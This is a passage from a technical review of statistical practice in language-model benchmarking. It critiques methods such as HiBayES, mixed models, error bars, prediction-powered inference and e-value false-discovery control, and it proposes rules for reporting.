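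The first HiBayES example estimates the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 47% (44% to 49%) on 1,257 coding items and 84% (83% to 85%) on 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging all the items together would give 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domain scores. A plain average of those scores, about 66%, corrects the same imbalance.

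Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional error bars are much narrower than theirs and could lead to overconfidence. But they compare conventional bars of one standard error with their own 95% intervals. An ordinary 95% interval for coding runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs. They also object that a paired t-test needs equal numbers of items in the two domains. But the coding and reasoning items are not pairs, and an unpaired test can handle unequal numbers.

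The example also shows how much a prior can matter. The prior gives a 95% probability that the spread between domains is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but each domain lies about 0.9 from their midpoint. In the estimates for coding and reasoning, the data from thousands of items outweigh this prior. The uncertainty about overall performance depends on it more, because only two domains provide evidence about the spread.

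The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, and HiBayES and ordinary t-tests give similar differences. GPT-4o does better on DS-1000, a data-science coding benchmark, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The equation has terms for the language model, domain and benchmark but none for the item, so it does not account for both language models answering the same items, or for items sharing passages in RACE-H, another of the four benchmarks.

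Luettgau and colleagues count two language models as different if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The second rule is unsafe. If one language model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and another gets 14 of 20, their intervals are about 77% to 82% and 48% to 85%. They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second could be 30 points worse. To show equivalence, an analyst needs to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and check that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit in either direction.

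The third example is the most useful because the data have a structure that a t-test can't represent. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for language model agents, at three levels of difficulty. Two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, ran at several levels of reasoning effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview ran only without reasoning. There were ten attempts per task in each setting, for a total of 11,650.

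Most tasks were solved every time or never. A binomial distribution with one success rate for many tasks would rarely produce that pattern, so Luettgau and colleagues use a beta-binomial distribution, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. A parameter φ controls how similar the rates are. Compared with the binomial, the variance of the number of successes in n attempts is larger by a factor of

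1 + (n − 1) / (φ + 1).

This is the design effect from section 5, with a correlation of 1/(φ + 1). If φ is 2, the mean score over ten attempts at a task has four times the variance it would have if the attempts were independent.

The beta-binomial equation predicted the data better than a binomial equation with the same terms and better than a null equation without reasoning effort. Luettgau and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the null equation also uses the binomial distribution, so its worse predictions could come from that or from leaving out reasoning effort. The individual estimates are better evidence. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on easy and medium tasks. For o1 on hard tasks, the interval included zero, so the effect is uncertain. The paper concludes that reasoning was ineffective there, which the interval doesn't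 show.

None of the three examples tests the claim about fewer than 20 data points. The smallest benchmark in the first two examples has 257 items, and the GAIA analysis uses thousands of attempts.

The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, says the method extends to many language models or benchmarks without statistical adjustments. Partial pooling makes chance differences less extreme. But unlike a Holm correction, it doesn't guarantee that an analyst who checks many pairs will find a false difference at most 5% of the time.

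### Twenty-five questions and a broader toolkit

In *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* (2025), Max Kuhn and Simon Couch of the statistical software company Posit argue that evaluators rely on too few statistical tools. They describe the large-sample formulas in Miller's paper as correct but "very myopic", and point out that generalized linear models have handled designs like these for decades.

Their own example has 25 questions about the programming language R. Three language models answered each question three times, and each answer was graded incorrect, partially correct or correct. They fitted an ordinal mixed model, which predicts the odds of reaching each grade or better. With this model, they didn't have to decide how many points a partially correct answer is worth or assume that an average over 25 questions is normally distributed.

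Claude 4 Sonnet's odds of a better grade were 1.73 times those of GPT-4.1, with a reported 95% interval of 0.92 to 3.26 and a p-value of 0.16. The interval and p-value are consistent only if the interval is a 90% one, in which case the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.7.

Kuhn and Couch prefer the Bayesian version, which gives a 92.1% probability that Claude is better. This is easier to understand than a p-value, but it adds no evidence. The two-sided p-value of 0.16 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.08, which already implies a probability of about 92%.

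Their equation gives each question a difficulty but doesn't allow a question to suit one language model more than another. If Claude gets a question right in all three runs because the question suits it, the equation treats the runs as three pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. Averaging the three runs and comparing the language models question by question would avoid that error, although it would require a score for partial credit.

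### When the equation is wrong or doesn't fit

A mixed model can account for questions, passages, subjects and repeated runs together and estimate how much each contributes to the variation in scores. But unlike a clustered standard error, it assumes a distribution for every random effect, and leaving out one term can change the result.

The rerun of GSM-Symbolic in section 6 shows how sensitive the results can be. Długosz and colleagues first fitted each equation once and used the p-values from the software. Eight of those fits failed to converge, meaning the software couldn't confirm it had found the best estimates. Switching to resampled templates changed whether an effect was significant in 14 of 132 cases, and nine of those 14 came from fits that had converged without warning.

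In 11 of the 14 cases, the effect was significant only in the single fit. This is probably because the equation gives each template its own difficulty but assumes that new versions reduce the log-odds of success equally in all templates. Resampling whole templates also accounts for differences in the size of the drop. Lin advises adding random slopes to the equation, which let an effect vary between items, unless the fit then fails. Lin suggests clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction as a simpler option for questions that share a scenario or passage.

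A model fit can also fail without an obvious sign. In an early simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero even though the data were clustered, so the mixed model gave the same results as an analysis that ignored clustering. Calculating a clustered standard error as well would reveal the problem.

Neither method solves the problem of unrepresentative items described in section 1, because both treat the benchmark's items or clusters as a random sample from the population the claim is about.

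### What simpler methods can do

Direct calculations avoid many of these problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimated the variances of paired differences for more than 100,000 pairs of language models without assuming a distribution for question difficulty. Repeated answers to each question let an analyst separate variance between questions from variance within them, so this part of NIST's approach doesn't require a mixed model.

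Wang also shows how much pairing and repetition alone can reduce the gap needed for significance. HumanEval has 164 questions. For two typical language models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question needs a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Either pairing the answers or averaging many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

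Wang finds that when each language model answers each question once, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to s(1 − s), where s is a model's accuracy. The gap between two models near 50% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would therefore have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Readers can use this rule to check a published comparison even without item-level results.

A direct calculation also gives each pair of models its own standard error. In the data from Mandujano Reyes, the paired standard errors range from 1.13 points for Yi-6B and its chat version to 1.40 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1. The mixed model assigns 1.30 points to every pair, which is too large for the two related models and too small for the other two.

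A mixed model is more useful when a claim involves several influences. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses one to estimate how accuracy depends on the amount of web text in a language, its grammatical distance, how finely a language model splits its words, the model's size and whether reasoning is on. The data consist of 69,000 cells with 20 instances each. These influences would be hard to separate with pairwise tests, because a language with little web text may also be grammatically distant. But the amount of web text has only one value per language, so the precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of languages. An equation without a language effect would greatly overstate that precision.

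## Proposed rules for reporting

Many of the reanalyses in the earlier sections were possible only because authors published details such as subtask scores, item counts or full lists of p-values. Most benchmark papers report less detail, and several groups have proposed rules for what a paper should include.

### How many papers use statistics at all

The best-known count of how many benchmark papers use statistics to compare models comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the Oxford Internet Institute. Only 16.0% of the 445 papers reviewed, about 71, did so. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark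 or substantially changed an old one.

The 16.0% figure is inexact. The review describes it in one place as the share of papers with "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" and in another as the share with "any statistical testing". A paper with error bars but no test fits only the first description. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 over 30 questions. On a yes-or-no question, that means they gave different answers for about one paper in four, although the presence of a test is probably easier to judge than most of what they coded. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

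The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, concludes that reported differences between models could be due to chance. This is a fair worry about small gaps, but it doesn't apply to a 20-point gap on 1,000 independent items, because readers can work out a rough standard error themselves.

*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) found a similar problem in an earlier count covering over 2,000 papers, which GPT-4o labeled with about 92% accuracy. About a quarter of the papers claiming state-of-the-art results included significance tests, a smaller share than among the other papers. A count of tests also shows little about how well authors understand them. De Wynter's own citation analysis treats the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as the probability that two samples share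 a distribution, the same misreading as in section 4.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, still relies on the 16% figure. The closest newer count, in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers documentation instead of statistics. It uses about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the collected records lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation. None had a link to a preregistration, a public plan that researchers file before collecting data. Many of the records come from leaderboards and shared databases, so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere.

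A field's reporting habits can change within a few years. According to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), about 80% of papers in that field have regularly reported standard deviations since 2022, up from 36.4% in 2017.

*ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, deliberately gives no intervals or tests because its outcomes are deterministic and its tasks are fixed. That is a sound reason for benchmark accuracy, since a rerun would give the same scores, but not for claims about which kinds of task agents find difficult in general. The paper does warn against reading much into tiny differences in its rankings.

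### Counts, units and subtask scores

Lin asks authors to report the number of clusters and the correlation within them. Readers can use these and the number of items to calculate the design effect. For MGSM, reporting "250 problems in ten languages, with a correlation of 0.28 within problems" instead of only "2,500 questions" lets readers work out how much smaller the effective sample size is. Authors should also say how they chose the items, because an interval meant to apply to new items assumes that the tested items are a random sample. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling.

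Stating the unit of analysis prevents readers from mistaking repeated measurements for independent ones. Writing "n = 11 models" beside the 77 correlations in section 8 would have made it obvious that they came from only 11 models.

The reason for stopping data collection matters too. Suppose a researcher adds items in equal batches, runs a test after each batch, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If there is no real difference, the chance of a false positive within ten batches is about 19%. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo notes in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* that the chance keeps growing with each further test, and reaches 100% if there is no limit. Lin suggests stopping instead when the interval is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale, so that the decision to stop doesn't depend on which side the result favors.

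Subtask scores belong beside the pooled score because an average can hide a failure. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, describes a configuration that averaged 0.92 but scored below 0.80 on two dimensions: comparing methods and stating limitations. The framework asks evaluators to set a minimum for each dimension before seeing the scores, so that they can't choose it to fit the result. The paper acknowledges that its own minimums were not set in advance.

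When subtasks are small, a model can fall below a fixed minimum by chance. A model whose true accuracy is 85% has about a 12% chance of scoring below 80% on 50 items. With ten such subtasks, the chance that at least one score falls below that minimum is 72%. Each subtask score therefore needs its own interval.

Reuel and colleagues propose that every published score come with its full path, from a family of benchmarks down to the exact subset and scoring rule. In their example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is actually its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by one source.

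### What an error bar should show

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo criticizes AI companies for often drawing error bars that extend one standard error on each side, frequently without a label. Such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, but viewers tend to assume it almost certainly does. The only organization Arawjo found using clearly labeled 95% intervals was METR, which evaluates AI models.

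A conference checklist reproduced in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) is more permissive. Authors may use error bars of one standard error if they label them as such. They should also explain how they calculated the bars and which source of variation the bars capture. Stating the source of variation is the most useful of these disclosures for pooled results, because a correctly labeled 95% interval for rerunning the same 30 questions can still be far too narrow for a claim about new questions.

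Readers often judge whether two models differ by checking whether their bars overlap. The table shows the p-value for the difference when two bars of equal length just touch.

| Type of bar | Models' scores uncorrelated | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error each side | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 95% interval | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

Checking whether two models' error bars overlap is an unreliable way to judge whether the models differ, because standard-error bars can separate when the evidence is weak and 95% intervals can overlap when it is strong. Switching to 95% intervals makes false claims of a difference less likely, but neither kind of bar accounts for pairing. An interval for the paired difference does, and it estimates the difference directly. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports one for each pair of models. Arawjo also favors charts in which the color fades beyond the 95% interval,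 because a sharp edge encourages viewers to treat values inside it as possible and values outside it as impossible.

An interval calculated only from the scores cannot reveal an error that all the scores share. Arawjo is mainly concerned with evaluations in which a language model grades the answers. Researchers often check that the grader agrees well with people on a small sample, then run ordinary tests on all its grades. In Arawjo's simulations, for many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a small, consistent bias stands out more when there is little random noise.

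The remedy, called prediction-powered inference, uses the human grades to estimate the bias. In its simplest form,

corrected score = average model grade on all items + average (human grade − model grade) on the items that people also graded.

Suppose a model grader gives an average score of 0.80 on 1,000 essays, but its scores average 0.05 too high on the 50 that people also graded. The corrected score is 0.75. If the model's grades have a standard deviation of 0.25, their average has a standard error of 0.008. If the gaps between human and model grades have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correction adds a standard error of 0.028, so the corrected score is much less certain than the average of the 1,000 model grades. Adding more essays would barely reduce this uncertainty without more human grades, so a paper should report the number of essays and the number of human grades.

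### Planned comparisons and abandoned prompts

An evaluation of ten models on eight subtasks allows 360 pairwise comparisons. Lin recommends choosing one or a few primary comparisons in advance and applying the Holm correction to them. Researchers can then treat the rest as exploratory. If the exploratory list has a fixed length, they can control the share of false findings in it. If the list is open-ended, Lin advises reporting estimates and intervals without claiming significance.

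Preregistration makes the primary comparison harder to change after the fact. Prompts usually need some trial and error first, so Lin suggests registering in two stages, once before developing the test and again before the main experiment. If the researchers later find a better analysis, they should report it beside the one they planned. However, a researcher can run the whole evaluation in an afternoon and register the result as a prediction the next day. A prediction is therefore more convincing if the items or models it concerns did not exist when it was registered.

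Lin wants authors to list every prompt, outcome and comparison they tried, including the prompts they abandoned, because reporting only the best prompt can overstate its score. If 20 prompts are equally good and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be 1.9 points too high on average.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. It contrasts this with guidelines for research on human–computer interaction, under which authors need to report only the prompts central to a paper's claims, because their time and space are limited. Supplementary files largely solve the space problem. Letting authors decide which prompts are central also leaves out the prompts that matter most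 here, because authors will rarely consider a prompt that lowered the score central.

Reporting effect sizes keeps readers from mistaking a small p-value for a large difference. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends planning the number of cases around the smallest difference that would matter clinically, and giving intervals so that readers can see how large an effect might be. Reporting differences in points on the rating scale also helps, because models' answers often vary so little that dividing a difference by their standard deviation can make it look large. If the standard deviation is 1, a shift of 0.1 points has a standardized size of 0.1, but if the standard deviation is 0.1, the same shift has a standardized size of 1.0.

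### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Some projects have no primary comparison because their purpose is to find surprises. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that question another model and report patterns in its behavior. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English.

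The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false claim, which is very strict for a long list. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported, counted as zero if nothing is reported. At a rate of 0.1, a list of ten discoveries would typically contain about one that is false, but readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

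Madras and colleagues measure evidence with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. When more data arrive, the gambler can bet that money again, which corresponds to multiplying the e-values together. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore check the evidence repeatedly, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

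The flexibility has a price. A p-value becomes an e-value through the formula

E = κ × p^(κ−1),

where the researcher picks κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.0001 become e-values of 2.2, 5 and 50.

The eBH procedure chooses discoveries by first ranking the e-values from largest to smallest. With K hypotheses and a target rate of α, the e-value at rank k must be at least K/(αk). The procedure finds the last rank that meets this requirement and counts every result down to that rank as a discovery. In this invented example, K is 10, α is 0.1, and the five e-values not shown are all below 3.

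| Rank | E-value | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 52 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 33 |
| 4 | 26 | 25 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 |

The first four are discoveries, even though the largest e-value would not have been enough alone. To see why the error rate holds, suppose the procedure reports k discoveries. Each false one makes up 1/k of the list, and its e-value is at least K/(αk), so that share is at most α/K times its e-value. Each true null hypothesis has an average e-value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected false share is at most α. This guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests, because averages add up in the same way whether or not the tests are independent.

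Madras and colleagues let five existing methods report patterns without a statistical test, on two text tasks and three image tasks. The false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. They then used half of each method's queries for fresh tests and applied eBH with a target rate of 0.1. The false discovery rates fell to around the target on average, though they stayed above it on some tasks. The methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same total number of queries.

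One source of that loss is that eBH requires the researcher to set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the researcher in the example had allowed for 50 hypotheses and tested only ten, every requirement would have been five times as high and there would have been no discoveries. The paper's method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep this from biasing the result, the agent that picks the next hypothesis receives only rough categories of evidence, not the model's answers. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same target rate.

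Nobody has a complete list of a model's real behaviors, so these error rates are estimates from retesting each reported pattern with 100 new queries. A pattern that passes this retest may still depend on how the agent writes its prompts, a question Madras and colleagues leave to later work.

### Whether to keep the threshold

Statisticians disagree about whether researchers should sort results into significant and non-significant. In 2016 the American Statistical Association published six principles on p-values. It said that conclusions and decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, called for full reporting, and warned that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect.

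*Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers read that one group of patients had lived 8.2 months on average and another 7.5, and had to say which group in the study had lived longer. They were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05, although the p-value had no bearing on the question. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also changed their answers at that threshold, and adding the association's principles to the prompt did not help.

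A significance threshold also creates false contrasts between subtasks. Suppose A beats B with p = 0.03 in Spanish and p = 0.10 in Japanese, on separate sets of items with equal standard errors. A paper might report that the advantage exists in Spanish but not in Japanese. However, a test of whether the advantage differs between the two languages gives a p-value of about 0.7.

Benjamini defends the p-value as a first filter that screens out results chance could easily explain. Selection can also distort the usual alternative, reporting only confidence intervals. With 20 subtasks and no real differences, an average of one 95% interval will exclude zero. If a paper reports only the intervals that exclude zero, none of them will contain the true difference, which is zero.

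Mayo also blames selection more than the tests. Researchers who search the data for a hypothesis can support it with a Bayesian measure as easily as with a p-value, and Mayo argues that abandoning error rates removes the grounds for objecting to this. On this view, a claim has little support if nobody has seriously tried to find its flaws, and the remedies are preregistration and corrections for multiple testing.

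How far this applies to leaderboards is unsettled. The philosopher Ben Jantzen suggested to Mayo that repeated submissions let developers fit their models to the public test data. Mayo pointed to safeguards such as hidden test sets, and the computer scientist Ben Recht reported that the expected overfitting doesn't seem to happen in practice, though he didn't know why. Mayo is not yet convinced that climbing a leaderboard is the same as hunting for a significant result.

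The two sides disagree more about how readers should use the reported information than about what authors should disclose. A significance threshold is useful when someone has to choose from a list, such as which of 200 suspected faults to investigate. A paper about a single pooled difference rarely needs a threshold, because the estimate and its interval already show how strong the evidence is.

### A pooled claim, before and after

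The invented evaluation from section 1 could appear in a paper like this:

> Model A significantly outperforms model B across arithmetic, history, coding and law (n = 4,000, p < 0.001).

The p-value counts ten identical answers to each item as separate evidence, and "across" suggests a lead in all four subtasks. Suppose the researcher had planned the overall comparison as the primary one and had also tried two other prompts. A better version would be:

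> Model A scored 70% and model B 66% on 400 independently written items, 100 per subtask. Each item counts once, with its ten answers averaged. The planned primary comparison was the paired difference over all items, which was 4 points (95% interval −0.7 to +8.7, p = 0.09). Secondary comparisons, with intervals adjusted for four subtasks, gave differences of +20 points in arithmetic (+7 to +33), +2 in history (−9 to +13), −2 in coding (−13 to +9) and −4 in law (−15 to +7). Two other prompts, listed in the appendix, gave overall differences of +3 and +5 points.

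The intervals apply to new items from the same four subtasks. An abstract would have room for only the main findings: "A led B by 20 points in arithmetic (adjusted 95% interval 7 to 33), but its overall lead of 4 points was not significant."
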